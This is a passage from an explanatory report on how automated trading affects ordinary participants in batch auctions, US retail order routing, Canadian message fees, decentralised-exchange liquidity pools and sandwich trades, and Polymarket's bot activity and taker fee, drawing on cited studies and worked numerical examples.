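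Batch auctions also cause delays. News that arrives just after one auction can't affect trade prices until the next. In a simulation by Aldridge, batch auctions did worse than continuous exchanges, partly because even the most urgent traders waited half an interval on average. With auctions every tenth of a second, the average wait would be a twentieth of a second, which would matter little to a person.

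Several European venues run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, but these auctions are little guide to what would happen if auctions replaced continuous trading. The European Union's markets regulator found that 99.9% of the orders in these auctions took their prices from another market, and about 80% of them traded at the midpoint of the continuous market's spread. Trading in these auctions may be cheap, but it depends on share prices set on other venues.

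Taiwan offers a better test, because its whole stock exchange used batch auctions until 2020. Between 2010 and 2014, the exchange shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5, and overall market quality improved. In 2020 it moved to continuous trading. Aldridge reports that small and medium-sized stocks then became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, while the accuracy of large stocks' prices hardly changed.

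That is evidence against slow auctions, but an interval of five seconds is 50 times as long as the one Budish and colleagues suggested. Not everyone in Taiwan shared in the improvement, either. Faster traders captured more of the gains from the switch, and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more than they had under batch auctions.

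## Retail share orders: people kept apart from the fastest traders

The American stock market is one of the most automated in the world, but individual investors, known in finance as retail investors, do a larger share of the trading there than they did in 2010. People therefore don't always leave markets full of bots. Retail investors' brokers send most of their orders to firms that fill them away from the exchanges, where the fastest traders race each other.

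### Are individuals leaving?

Public records of stock trades don't show which orders came from individuals, so analysts have to estimate how much of the volume is theirs. The personal-finance site LendEDU reports estimates by the investment bank Jefferies, and the exchange operator MEMX gives its own figure in *Retail Trading Insights* (2025). For 2026, *Market Rally Helps US Stock Turnover To Top $1T A Day* (Shekhawat, 2026) quotes Bloomberg Intelligence. *Retail Stock Trading Just Halved From Its Peak* (Bashir, 2026) relies on a newsletter, The Kobeissi Letter, and *Retail Investors Take Charge* (Miller, 2026) relies on the trading firm Citadel Securities.

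| Estimate by | Period | Individuals' share of US share trading |
|---|---|---|
| Jefferies | Average since 2010 | 15.8% |
| Jefferies | Third quarter of 2025 | 20.1% |
| MEMX | September 2025 | 30–37% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | March 2026 | Nearly 20% |
| The Kobeissi Letter | March 2026 | 8.1% |
| Citadel Securities | June 2026 | About 35% |

These figures differ too much to establish the level. In *A (Sub)penny for Your Thoughts*, Barber, Huang and colleagues (2024) placed 85,000 retail trades to test a standard method of identifying them. The method looks for prices that include a fraction of a cent, and it recognised only 35% of the trades.

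The trend is clearer, as Jefferies' estimate for late 2025 is nearly double its figure for 2010. The Kobeissi Letter's measure fell by almost half between November 2025 and March 2026, but Citadel Securities reported that retail share trades in May beat the previous record by more than 10%. *A record week for retail buying* (Kawa, 2026), published on a news site owned by the broker Robinhood, reports that Robinhood's customers bought more individual shares, net of sales, over five days in late September than ever before.

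Volume can rise without more people taking part. The broker Webull had a record quarter in 2026 after a change to the American rule on day trading, and *Webull Rockets 13% on Record Quarter as Day-Trader Rule Change Fuels Volume* (Moadel, 2026) attributes the record to existing customers trading more, rather than to a large number of new accounts. However, MEMX cites official statistics showing that 58% of American households now own shares, after a surge in ownership that followed the move to commission-free trading.

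### Where a small order goes

When a customer of a retail broker taps "buy", the broker usually sends the order to a wholesaler, an automated trading firm that sells the customer the shares itself, without going through an exchange. The main wholesalers are Citadel Securities, Virtu, Jane Street and Susquehanna. All off-exchange trading, including trades between large institutions, made up 50.1% of American share volume in July 2026, according to Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026).

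Wholesalers want these orders because they carry little information about future prices. Someone who buys ten shares after payday rarely knows where the price will be in a minute. On an exchange, a market maker can't distinguish that buyer from a fund about to buy a million shares, or from a fast firm that has just seen prices jump in Chicago. A wholesaler, though, knows which broker sent the order. A 1991 industry report cited by Battalio and Holden (2001) found that firms buying orders from brokers normally excluded professional traders' orders. Poker sites that match players by skill separate their customers similarly.

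Suppose the best public prices for a share are $49.95 for sellers and $50.05 for buyers, and the share is worth the midpoint, $50. A customer who buys on the exchange pays 5 cents over the midpoint. The wholesaler charges $50.02 instead, and the 3-cent saving is called price improvement. These invented figures show how the wholesaler can afford it:

| Cents per share | Order on the exchange | Retail order at the wholesaler |
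|---|---|---|
| Customer pays above the midpoint | 5 | 2 |
| Maker's average loss to better-informed traders | 4 | 0.5 |
| Maker's running costs | 1 | 1 |
| Payment to the broker | 0 | 0.2 |
| Left for the maker | 0 | 0.3 |

The broker's 0.2 cents a share, or 20 cents on an order for 100 shares, is called payment for order flow. The wholesaler could have given that money to the customer as a better price, and a broker might be tempted to choose the wholesaler that pays most. American rules therefore require brokers to seek the most favourable terms reasonably available, a duty called best execution. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, penalised Robinhood for taking high payments at the expense of price improvement, among other failings.

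Payment for order flow is small for shares but large for options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price. Ernst and Spatt (2022) find that the option market makers who pay brokers give retail customers worse prices, at a cost of billions of dollars a year.

The arrangement protects people only when they take a price already on offer. MEMX notes that if a customer names a price and waits, the order usually goes to an exchange. A fast trader can then accept it once the price is out of date, which is latency arbitrage at the customer's expense.

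### The same order at six accounts

Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025), in *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*, measured what customers really pay. They placed the same orders at the same time in six accounts at five brokers. They placed 85,000 orders in all, mostly for about $100 each, and usually sold the shares about half an hour after buying them. The table uses the results they presented in 2024. Its costs leave out commissions, which only IBKR Pro charged.

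| Account | Payment to the broker, cents per share | Price improvement, cents per share | Cost of buying and then selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD Ameritrade | 0.10 | 7.8 | 0.07% |
| E*Trade | 0.18 | 5.6 | 0.20% |
| Fidelity | 0 | 6.5 | 0.23% |
| Robinhood | 0.22 | 4.4 | 0.31% |
| IBKR Lite | Not available | 3.6 | 0.44% |
| IBKR Pro | 0 | 2.8 | 0.46% |
| Trading at the public quotes | | 0 | 0.62% |

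The percentages are high because the sample included many shares with wide spreads. Customers at all six accounts got better prices than the public quotes, but trading through the most expensive account cost more than six times as much as through the cheapest. Someone who bought and sold $1,000 of these shares on each of 250 trading days would pay about $180 a year at TD Ameritrade and $785 at Robinhood.

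Payment for order flow explains little of this gap. IBKR Pro took no payment, and its customers got the worst prices. If Robinhood had passed its whole payment on to customers, that would have closed only 0.2 cents of the 3.4-cent gap with TD Ameritrade. The gap between those two brokers was just as wide when both sent an order to the same wholesaler, so wholesalers gave different brokers' customers different prices for the same trade.

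Schwarz and colleagues suspect that some brokers' customers cost wholesalers more to trade with. IBKR's may be better informed, while Robinhood's may tend to buy the same share at the same time, leaving the wholesaler short of it. They couldn't observe this directly, but they found that price improvement varied by a similar amount with how one-sided the market's orders were at the time, which makes the explanation plausible. If they are right, wholesalers sort people by broker as well as separating them from fast traders, and a customer who costs little to trade with pays more when the same broker's other customers cost more.

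Competition among wholesalers might narrow these differences, but researchers disagree about how well it works. Huang, Jorion and colleagues (2024), in *Who Is Minding the Store?*, found that most brokers kept sending orders to wholesalers with a record of worse prices. In a draft from March 2024, they calculated that choosing wholesalers by past performance would cut customers' trading costs by 34%, and that existing wholesalers cut costs by 14% after a new rival arrived. Dyhrberg, Shkilko and Werner (2025), in *The retail execution quality landscape*, find instead that a big new rival raises costs, because the largest wholesalers are cheapest due to their size and lose some of that advantage when the rival enters. Both could be right about different brokers or periods.

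According to Global Trading's *US market makers improved retail equity pricing by $3.2bn compared with exchanges*, four large wholesalers saved retail customers $3.2 billion in 2024 compared with public quotes. That probably overstates the benefit, because the official best price has generally ignored offers of fewer than 100 shares. If someone on an exchange is offering 50 shares at $50.03, the official price can still be $50.05. A wholesaler that charges $50.03 then gets credit for saving the customer 2 cents a share, even though the same price was available on the exchange.

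### Who pays for the separation

The public quote is also a doubtful benchmark because wholesalers may have made it worse. In what critics call cream-skimming, wholesalers take the harmless orders, so the traders left on the exchange are better informed on average and market makers there have to charge more.

In the earlier market with 900 uninformed traders and 100 informed ones, moving half of the uninformed traders elsewhere raised the cost for the rest from 5 cents a trade to 9.1 cents. If everyone trades once, the 450 who move save $22.50 in total, the 450 who stay pay $18.40 more, and the informed traders earn $4.10 less. Most of the saving therefore comes at the expense of the uninformed traders who stay. In the stock market, that group includes pension funds and mutual funds, which invest money for ordinary people.

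Suppose retail customers place a fifth of all orders for the $50 share. If everyone traded on the exchange, market makers would lose an average of 3.3 cents an order to better-informed traders and would charge 4.3 cents to cover that loss and their costs. Compared with that charge, retail customers save 2.3 cents by going to the wholesaler, and everyone else pays 0.7 cents more. Comparing the wholesaler's price with the public quote overstates the retail saving, at 3 cents, because the quote is higher when retail orders go elsewhere.

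In *Cream-Skimming or Profit-Sharing?*, Easley, Kiefer and O'Hara (1996) looked for this effect in shares that traded both in New York and on the Cincinnati Stock Exchange, which received orders bought from brokers. They estimated from the pattern of trades how much information the orders carried, and found a significant difference between the two exchanges, consistent with cream-skimming.

Moving retail orders back to public exchanges doesn't necessarily help the other traders there. In 2012 Canada restricted the filling of retail orders in dark pools, which are trading venues that don't display their offers. More offers then appeared on the public exchanges, but retail traders received less price improvement. Large institutions' trading costs also rose, although in theory the institutions should have gained from the return of harmless retail orders.

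### Auctions dropped, price protection in doubt

American regulators have considered making wholesalers compete for individual orders. In December 2022 the SEC proposed a rule that would have put certain retail orders through an auction before a wholesaler could fill them, according to the law firm Proskauer. A pension fund could then have bid for the harmless orders that it rarely finds on an exchange. The SEC dropped the plan in June 2025. The SEC's *Regulation Best Execution* (2025) records that the agency also withdrew a proposal for its own best-execution standard.

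In June 2026 the SEC went further and proposed abolishing the order protection rule. *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, explains that the rule requires trading venues, including wholesalers, to have procedures that prevent trades at prices worse than the best one displayed on an exchange. This is why the wholesaler in the example can't normally charge more than $50.05. The SEC argues that modern technology makes good prices easy to find, and that brokers' duty of best execution is enough protection. Both Wall Street and individuals have criticised the plan, according to Bilanz's *Regelstreit in den USA* (2026). Changes could come in early 2027, according to Lyudvig's *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (2026).

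The rule also gives traders a reason to post good prices in public. When adopting it, the SEC warned that people would post fewer competitive offers if others could bypass them. That would widen public spreads, and retail customers would probably pay some of the difference even if they never traded on an exchange, because wholesalers base their prices on the public quote.

The SEC has also delayed until November 2027 a rule that would let exchanges quote some shares in half-cent steps. When a share's spread is stuck at one cent, a wholesaler can beat every exchange's price by a fraction of a cent, because exchanges may not quote in steps that small. Smaller steps would let the exchanges compete for those orders.

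### Canada charges for messages

Canadian dealers may not fill retail orders themselves, so small investors there trade on public markets alongside fast traders. In April 2012 Canada's market regulator, which had previously charged only for trades, began to charge for every message, including each new, changed or cancelled order. *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) used the change to study what happens to people when fast traders are less active.

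The fee was tiny, at about $0.00022 a message. The average heavy user sent 250,000 messages a day, which would have cost about $55. But traders didn't know in advance what their bills would be, and total messages fell by roughly 30%. Heavy users traded mostly as makers. The table gives averages, in basis points, for 248 companies in the months before and after the change.

| | March 2012 | April 2012 |
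|---|---|---|
| Half the quoted spread | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Retail traders' cost as takers | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Retail traders' return by the end of the day | −3.9 | −6.4 |
| Retail traders' return on waiting orders | −1.6 | −5.2 |
| Institutions' return as takers | +3.2 | +7.2 |

Retail traders' overall return fell by roughly $2.50 on every $10,000 traded, a statistically significant drop. The small rise in their costs as takers was not significant. Most of the fall in return came from their waiting orders, which make up nearly half of what they trade and lost more to price moves after the fee. Large institutions, meanwhile, did better as takers.

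In another version of the study by Malinova and colleagues, spreads rose by 13%, retail traders paid 9% more when taking liquidity, and 30% fewer of their orders to trade immediately went through. The two versions differ on which costs rose, but in both, retail traders were worse off with less high-frequency trading.

In the betting model, a cost that fell only on bots reduced people's losses. Canada's fee increased them because it fell mainly on makers, who send many messages for each trade. A bot that waits for an out-of-date price and then accepts it sends few messages, so it would pay little.

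The evidence covers only the month before and the month after the change, and the researchers had no similar market without the fee to compare it with. They adjusted for market volatility and knew of no other event that could explain the sudden drop in messages. *The Impact of High Frequency Traders on Retail and Institutional Traders*, a longer study by Malinova, Park and Riordan, found that retail traders' losses as takers in Toronto, which were closely related to the spread, declined between 2006 and 2012. The results for retail traders' waiting orders were mixed.

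### When the decision costs more than the trade

Small traders can lose to fast ones when their orders meet in the same market. Marketplace's *Study finds small investors losing out to computers* (2012) reported that small traders in S&P 500 futures lost an average of $5.05 a trade. A contract was worth more than $50,000, so the loss was around 0.01% of the money at stake. Losses of that size would add up for someone who traded many times a day, but they can't explain how badly most day traders do.

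Suppose someone buys and sells $5,000 of shares 200 times in a year and ends up $4,000 behind an index fund. If each round trip costs 0.2%, as it did at E*Trade, execution accounts for $2,000 of the shortfall. Moving to an account where each round trip costs 0.07% would save $1,300. Even if execution cost nothing, the trader would still be $2,000 behind because of what they bought and when.

Barber, Lee, Liu and Odean (2009), in *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?*, measured these losses for all of Taiwan, using every investor's trades from 1995 to 1999. Trading reduced individuals' returns by 3.8 percentage points a year, and their total losses equalled 2.2% of the country's GDP. Commissions and a tax on share sales made up about two-thirds of the losses, badly chosen trades 27%, and poor market timing the rest. Individuals lost money on trades in which they were takers,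 while institutions profited.

High-speed bots can't have caused those losses, because Taiwan's exchange was still matching orders in batches and nobody could profit by being a millionth of a second faster. The same four researchers later studied Taiwanese day traders from 1992 to 2006 and estimated that fewer than 1% could reliably make money after costs.

*Day Trading for a Living?*, by Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti, followed everyone who began day trading Brazilian stock-index futures between 2013 and 2015. Among those who kept at it for more than 300 days, 97% lost money, and only 1.1% earned more than the minimum wage. Bots may have taken some of this money, since futures are zero-sum before fees, but the share of traders who lost doesn't show how much. Day traders in Taiwan had similarly poor odds in a market without bots. Measuring the bots' part would require something like Canada's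 fee, which changed what the bots did while people went on trading much as before.

Only about 8% of the Brazilian beginners lasted more than 300 days. Unravelling would require each departure to make trading worse for those who stayed, and high turnover among beginners doesn't show that. In Taiwan, individuals still did about 90% of the trading in the late 1990s, despite heavy losses.

Shareholders can also lose money by trading and not notice, because a rising market can hide the loss. In a year when the market rises 10%, someone whose trading costs them 3.8 percentage points still finishes 6.2% up, and may credit the gain to skill. Poker players have no market gain to offset their losses, so one who lost 3.8% of their stakes would end up with less money.

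## Decentralised exchanges: small liquidity providers against arbitrage bots

On stock exchanges, fast trading firms replaced human market makers. A decentralised exchange lets ordinary people do the job again. It is a program that swaps one crypto token for another without a company holding anyone's money. It runs on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly. These exchanges handled up to $420 billion of trades a month in 2025, according to *Equilibrium Liquidity and Risk Offsetting in Decentralised Markets* (2025). Uniswap, one of the largest, began on the Ethereum blockchain.

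People deposit tokens in a pool, and a program uses the pool to trade with anyone. The depositors, known as liquidity providers, share a fee on each trade. A formula sets the prices, so the providers don't quote their own. Traders call this arrangement an automated market maker.

### How a pool loses money to a bot

The best-known formula is xy = k, where x and y are the amounts of the two tokens in the pool. Trades change x and y but not k. The price of the first token, measured in the second, is y/x.

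Suppose a pool holds 100 ether (Ethereum's own currency) and $200,000 in a token worth a dollar. The price of ether in the pool is $2,000, and k is 20 million. The price on Binance, a large conventional crypto exchange, then jumps to $2,420. The pool still offers ether at $2,000, because its price changes only when somebody trades. Leaving fees aside, a bot can now profit:

1. The bot buys ether from the pool, and each purchase raises the pool's price.
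2. It stops when the pool's price reaches $2,420. The pool then holds 90.91 ether and $220,000, which still multiply to 20 million.
3. The bot has paid $20,000 for 9.09 ether. It sells them on Binance for $22,000 and makes $2,000.

The pool is now worth $440,000. If the depositors had kept their tokens at home, they would have $442,000.

If the price then falls back to $2,000, the bot buys 9.09 ether on Binance for $18,182, sells them to the pool for $20,000, and makes another $1,818. Crypto traders call the depositors' earlier loss "impermanent" because the pool again holds 100 ether and $200,000. But if the pool had made its two trades at Binance's prices, it would have $3,818 more, which is the amount the bot made.

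Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing*, named this shortfall. Loss-versus-rebalancing, or LVR, is the difference between the pool and a portfolio that always holds the same amount of ether but trades at the outside price. For a pool that uses xy = k, they showed that

LVR per day, as a share of the pool's value = σ²/8,

where σ is the daily volatility, roughly the size of a typical day's price move. If σ is 5%, the pool loses about 0.031% a day, or $125 on $400,000. Doubling the volatility quadruples the loss.

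Depositors come out ahead of the rebalancing portfolio when

fee × daily trading volume ÷ pool value > σ²/8.

With 5% volatility and a 0.3% fee, liquidity providers break even against bots if ordinary traders trade about 10% of the pool's value each day. With a 0.05% fee, that rises to over 60%. The formula assumes that bots pay no fees and react instantly. In practice, a bot paying a 0.3% fee ignores any price gap smaller than that, so the real loss is lower.

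Milionis and colleagues liken this to latency arbitrage on stock exchanges, with the pool as a market maker that never updates its own quotes. They tested the idea on data from Uniswap's main ether–dollar pool for August 2021 to July 2022. Depositors lost 6.2% over the year because the price of ether fell. Bots did not cause the loss, since fees exceeded LVR by 8.2% of the pool's value. Over 99.99% of the variation in depositors' returns came from the price of ether, so they can tell almost nothing from their account balance about what bots are taking.

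### A few firms make most of the trades

Arbitrage with conventional exchanges is the largest source of trading on Ethereum's decentralised exchanges, according to *Second Thoughts* (2026). Bots therefore probably account for more of the trading volume on these exchanges than any other group.

Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, identified 7.2 million of these trades between August 2023 and March 2025. They estimate that 19 large operators took $233.8 million, or about $32 a trade, before subtracting what they paid for priority on the blockchain. Some of that money came from traders rather than depositors, because a large order can by itself move a pool's price away from the price on other exchanges.

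Daily arbitrage trades rose about sevenfold over the period, while the number of successful operators fell as bots drove out other bots. Before October 2024, 23 operators accounted for nearly all the volume. By early 2025 only 11 remained, and three of those had 90% of the volume.

### When depositors leave

When some depositors leave a simple pool, those who stay can end up better off, unlike in most of the earlier examples. Suppose ordinary traders swap $100,000 a day at a fee of 0.3%, whatever the pool's size, so depositors collect $300. With 5% volatility, a pool of $1.2 million loses $375 a day to bots. Depositors lose a net $75 a day, so some withdraw. The fees stay the same, but the losses shrink with the pool. At $960,000, the losses are also $300 and nobody else needs to leave.

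But a smaller pool gives traders worse prices. Someone who spends $10,000 on ether pays about 1.7% above the starting price in the larger pool and 2.1% in the smaller one. If trading falls in proportion to the pool, the departures don't help those who stay. If it falls faster, the departures lower the returns of those who stay, which leads more of them to leave.

### Choosing a price range

Uniswap v3, released in 2021, lets depositors choose the range of prices at which the pool may use their tokens. With ether at $2,000, a deposit that covers only prices from $1,653 to $2,420 provides as much liquidity within that range as a deposit 11 times as large that covers every price. It therefore earns 11 times the fees and incurs 11 times the LVR of a deposit of the same size that covers every price. If the price leaves the range, the deposit earns nothing until the price returns or the owner moves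 the range.

This favours software that can watch the market all day. A bot can deposit tokens just before a large order and withdraw them right after, which traders call just-in-time liquidity. Suppose a pool's ordinary depositors earn $100 a day in fees and lose $80 to arbitrage. If just-in-time bots take 30% of the fees and avoid the arbitrage trades, the ordinary depositors' daily profit of $20 becomes a loss of $10. Taking the profitable trades and leaving the rest resembles wholesalers' cream-skimming in the stock market.

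Sadeghi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All LPs Are Equal*, measured the effect in large Uniswap pools from February to November 2025. They separated deposits that lasted under 20 seconds from longer ones, which they call passive, and valued each trade at Binance's prices 15 seconds later. The table shows depositors' gain or loss, after fees, per $10,000 traded in Ethereum's main ether–dollar pools.

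| Uniswap version | Fee | All depositors | Passive depositors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30% | +$9.32 | +$9.32 |
| 3 | 0.05% | −$1.15 | −$1.51 |
| 3 | 0.30% | −$0.71 | −$0.87 |
| 4 | 0.05% | −$3.03 | −$3.07 |
| 4 | 0.30% | −$0.88 | −$0.91 |

Passive depositors lost money in all 21 version 3 and 4 pools that charged 0.05%, although some of those estimates are too uncertain to rule out a small gain. They made money in all five version 2 pools, where depositors cannot choose a price range. But the version 2 pool in the table handled only about a fiftieth as much trading as the version 3 pool with the 0.05% fee.

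Short-lived deposits explain only part of these losses. On Arbitrum, a faster blockchain linked to Ethereum, they were rare in most version 3 pools, but passive depositors in the main ether–dollar pool lost 77 cents per $10,000 traded. Most of the losses there came from arbitrage.

### Who provides the liquidity

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, examined whether Uniswap had opened market making to everyone. Its paper *Decentralised dealers* (2024) divides liquidity providers on Uniswap version 3 into "sophisticated" and "retail" groups by behaviour and position size. Ledger Insights' article *BIS research finds pros dominate crypto DEX DeFi exchanges* gives the main figures.

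| | Retail | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| Share of providers | 93% | 7% |
| Average position | $29,000 | $3.7 million |
| Share of liquidity | 15–35% | 65–85% |
| Share of fees | 10–25% | 75–90% |

The split in liquidity partly reflects the method, since the researchers grouped providers by position size, so the difference in returns is more informative. Sophisticated providers earned 0.03 percentage points a day more than retail ones, or almost $9 a day on a $29,000 position. On volatile days the gap was 0.076 percentage points. Retail providers lost money on more than half of the days in the study, according to Protos' *TradFi tactics win on Uniswap v3 says BIS study*.

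"Sophisticated" doesn't mean automated, and a small provider can run a bot. But the sophisticated group kept its price ranges less than half as wide as the retail group's, and narrow ranges need frequent attention.

Newer evidence from Base, another fast blockchain, looks even worse for providers. Urusov, Berezovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Liquidity provision in CLMMs*, reconstructed the results of 32,816 providers in four ether–dollar pools between September 2024 and July 2025 and found that only 15.7% made a profit. These results include changes in the price of ether and leave out hedges and any rewards from outside the pool, so they don't show how much providers lost to bots. The sample excludes anyone who made no withdrawal during the period.

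Heimbach (2022) concluded in *Risks and Returns of Uniswap V3 Liquidity Providers* that "retail traders do not stand a chance" in version 3. Four years later, thousands of small providers were still providing liquidity. The evidence on whether they give up is weak. The BIS found that sophisticated providers' share of transactions rose from 40–50% at version 3's launch to 70–80% by the end of 2023, but this may be only because the sophisticated providers adjusted their positions more often.

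Managed vaults make exit harder to measure. A vault pools many people's tokens and adjusts the price range in which those tokens are available for trading. Sadeghi and colleagues identify providers by blockchain address, so a vault with a thousand small customers looks like one large provider. If small providers moved into vaults, they would appear to have left, even though they still owned the tokens.

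### Sandwich trades

Bots also take money from people who trade in the pools. On Ethereum, a new order normally waits in public view until a specialist called a block builder adds it to the next block, a batch of transactions that comes every 12 seconds. Orders in a block execute one after another, so their sequence affects the price each one gets. In a sandwich trade, a bot sees someone's order waiting, buys the same token just before it, and sells just after it. The bot's purchase raises the price that person pays.

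*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) gives an example from May 2025 in which someone spent 0.83 ether, then worth about $2,000, on a token called RATO. A bot had bought RATO immediately beforehand, so the person received about 157 million tokens instead of 167 million, or 6% fewer. The bot then sold its tokens and took in $128 more than it had spent.

Research on this problem goes back to *Flash Boys 2.0*, by Daian and colleagues (2019), which Aldridge credits with documenting bots that bid against one another through transaction fees to get ahead of other people's trades. Ethereum averaged more than 4,400 sandwich trades a day between October 2022 and September 2024.

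Traders can limit the damage by setting the worst price they will accept. On a $1,000 trade, a limit of 1% caps the loss at about $10. A limit of 0.1% caps it at $1, which may be too little for a bot to pursue, but the trade will fail more often when the price moves for other reasons. Aldridge notes that the blockchain's transaction charge is usually the largest cost of a small trade.

### What could protect people

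A pool could raise its fee when prices become volatile. Unlike a poker site's rake, the fee goes to the people losing to the bots. In the $960,000 pool, a rise in daily volatility from 5% to 10% increases the loss from $300 to $1,200. To cover that from $100,000 of trading, the fee would have to rise from 0.3% to 1.2%, and many traders would go elsewhere. The higher fee would also make bots wait for larger price gaps, so a smaller fee increase might be enough.

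A pool could also auction the right to trade first with it in each block and give the proceeds to its depositors. If two bots both expect to make $2,000, competition should push the winning bid close to that. Bots already pay block builders for priority. Wu and colleagues found that operators tied to one builder handed over most of what they made. An auction would redirect that money to depositors, but the bids might be low because three operators do 90% of the volume.

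Batch settlement, which economists have also proposed for stock exchanges, could eliminate the loss. In one design that Aldridge describes, every trade in a batch gets the price the pool quotes after the batch. In the first example, competing bots would have to pay $2,420 for each ether they bought. The pool would sell 8.68 ether for $21,000 and be worth $442,000, the same as if the depositors had kept their tokens. A sandwich would also fail, because the bot and its target would pay the same price. Ethereum users already wait for the next block, so batching need not delay them much.

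Private routing protects traders but not depositors. The user sends an order straight to block builders, so bots watching for pending orders can't see it. Some services also let selected bots bid to trade just after the order, and return part of the proceeds to the user.

Trades sent through these private channels can still be sandwiched. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) found 2,932 sandwiches of private Ethereum trades in November and December 2024, which cost the victims about $409,000. One address was targeted 28 times. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) searched three years of records to June 2026 for sandwiches of orders that should have had some protection.

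| Blockchain | Sandwiches | Bots | Bots' profit after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $345 million |
| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | $643,000 |
| Ethereum | 30,607 | 7 | $255,000 |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | $2,400 |
| Arbitrum | 0 | 0 | $0 |

Ethereum's figure comes to about 28 a day, far below the 4,400 a day in the earlier count. Private routing seems to help a good deal, although a proper comparison would need to know how many trades were sent privately and how many publicly. Solana has no public waiting area, so its figure covers both ordinary orders and those from users who asked for protection.

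Orders leak to bots in different ways on different blockchains. On Solana, Heimbach and colleagues traced many of the early attacks to a small group of validators, the computers that add new blocks. From 2025, the victims were concentrated among users of particular trading apps. Tron processes orders in the sequence they arrive, but bots can still see an order and race it to the validator. On Base, a software fault exposed waiting orders for a time, and other victims traded so predictably that a bot didn't need to see their orders. Arbitrum's design is much like Base's, so the absence of attacks there may mean only that nobody has yet found a way to carry them out.

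## Polymarket: a public record of every bet

Like the decentralised exchanges, Polymarket records its trades on a blockchain, so anyone can see which account made a trade, when, and at what price. Researchers who study poker sites or stock exchanges usually have to get such data from the operator or a regulator. Outsiders have used Polymarket's public records to count the bots and calculate what hundreds of thousands of accounts won or lost.

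### How a bet reaches the blockchain

Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, describe how Polymarket creates the shares that people trade. When one user bids 60 cents for a Yes share and another bids 40 cents for a No share, Polymarket's computers match the bids, and a program on the blockchain takes the combined dollar and creates one share of each kind. Either user can sell before the question settles. If a Yes holder and a No holder offer to sell at prices that add up to a dollar, the program destroys both shares and pays out the dollar.

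Polymarket matches orders on its own computers and sends only completed trades to the Polygon blockchain. The public record therefore leaves out offers that nobody accepted. It identifies the maker and the taker by their wallets, not their names, but a wallet's trades show when the trader is active and how quickly the trader acts.

### Counting the bots

Bitquery's census covers all 1.65 billion trades between 1 September 2025 and 19 August 2026, which were worth $34 billion and involved 2.35 million wallets. Only 12,685 wallets, about 0.5%, met its bot test of rapid, round-the-clock orders, but they made 63% of the trades and accounted for 28% of the money. If a wallet counts as a bot only in the months when it met the test, those shares fall to 56.5% and 24%.

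Bitquery sells blockchain data and advertises its service next to these results, so it benefits from a striking finding. But it explains its method in detail, and anyone can repeat the count from the public record.

The bots don't all belong to one firm. The largest did about a twentieth of the bots' trading, and the ten largest did about a sixth. One of them, swisstony, made nearly 6 million trades in almost 190,000 markets, typically a second or two apart.

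Bots are most active just before a market settles:

| Time left before settlement | Money traded | Bots' share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | $5.1 billion | 55% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | $1.4 billion | 31% |
| An hour to a day | $16.2 billion | 26% |
| A day to a week | $3.5 billion | 19% |
| More than a week | $3.9 billion | 16% |

Much of the money in the top row comes from five- or 15-minute markets in which people bet on whether bitcoin or another cryptocurrency will go up or down. The row also includes the closing minutes of slower markets.

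*Faster, Shorter, More Automated* (Armani, 2026) found a similar pattern with a looser test that classified takers as bots by how often they traded in February and March 2026. Bots accounted for 55% of the volume in five-minute markets, 62% in 15-minute markets and 31% in those lasting four hours or more. In the five-minute markets, about 6,200 bots made 56 million trades, while 44,000 casual traders made 166,000, or about four each. Armani works for Dune, which also sells blockchain data.

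The bots' share of money on the whole exchange roughly doubled, from about 16% in September 2025 to 31% in August 2026. Over the same period, the share of money in trades with a bot on at least one side rose from about a quarter to 49%.

For every $100 of trades in August, bots took part in $48.60. Counting both sides of each trade gives $200 of trading, and bots did 30.8% of that, or $61.60. Bots must therefore have been on both sides of $13 of the trades, which leaves $35.60 in which a bot traded with a person. People did the other $138.40 of the trading, so about 26% of their trading was with bots. The same calculation for September 2025 gives about 11%. Most of people's trading is still with other people, or at least with wallets that didn't meet Bitquery's test for bots.

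### What the taker fee changed

For years Polymarket charged no trading fees, so users as a group broke even. On 7 January 2026 it began charging takers in the short crypto markets and a few sports. By the end of March it had extended the fee to most kinds of market, according to Qin and Yang's *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026). The fee is highest when a share costs about 50 cents and shrinks as the outcome becomes more certain. The Defiant's *Polymarket Bets on Degens* reported that Polymarket initially said it would pass all the money to makers. By the end of March it was passing on only 20–25%, according to Armani.

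Many users thought Polymarket was targeting bots with its new fee. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Users Approve Of New Fees On 15-Minute Crypto Markets* quotes traders who expected the fee to hurt bots that only took liquidity and encourage bots that provided it.

A taker fee can deter bots from buying at outdated prices. Suppose bitcoin has just risen, so a share offered at 50 cents is now worth 51. A fast bot that buys it gains 2% on average. A 2% fee cancels that gain, so the bot leaves the offer alone and the maker avoids a loss. A person who wants to bet anyway also pays the fee, and benefits only if makers respond to their smaller losses and their rebates by offering better prices.

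The fee didn't drive bots out of Polymarket, since their share of the money kept rising. It may have changed which bots did well, but the totals can't show that. Bots paid 37% of all fees on 28% of the money, or about 50% more per dollar traded than everyone else, partly because Polymarket introduced the fee first in the fast markets, where bots are most active. In the betting model, a fee helps people only to the extent that bots pay more per dollar than people do, and people still pay nearly two-thirds of these fees.

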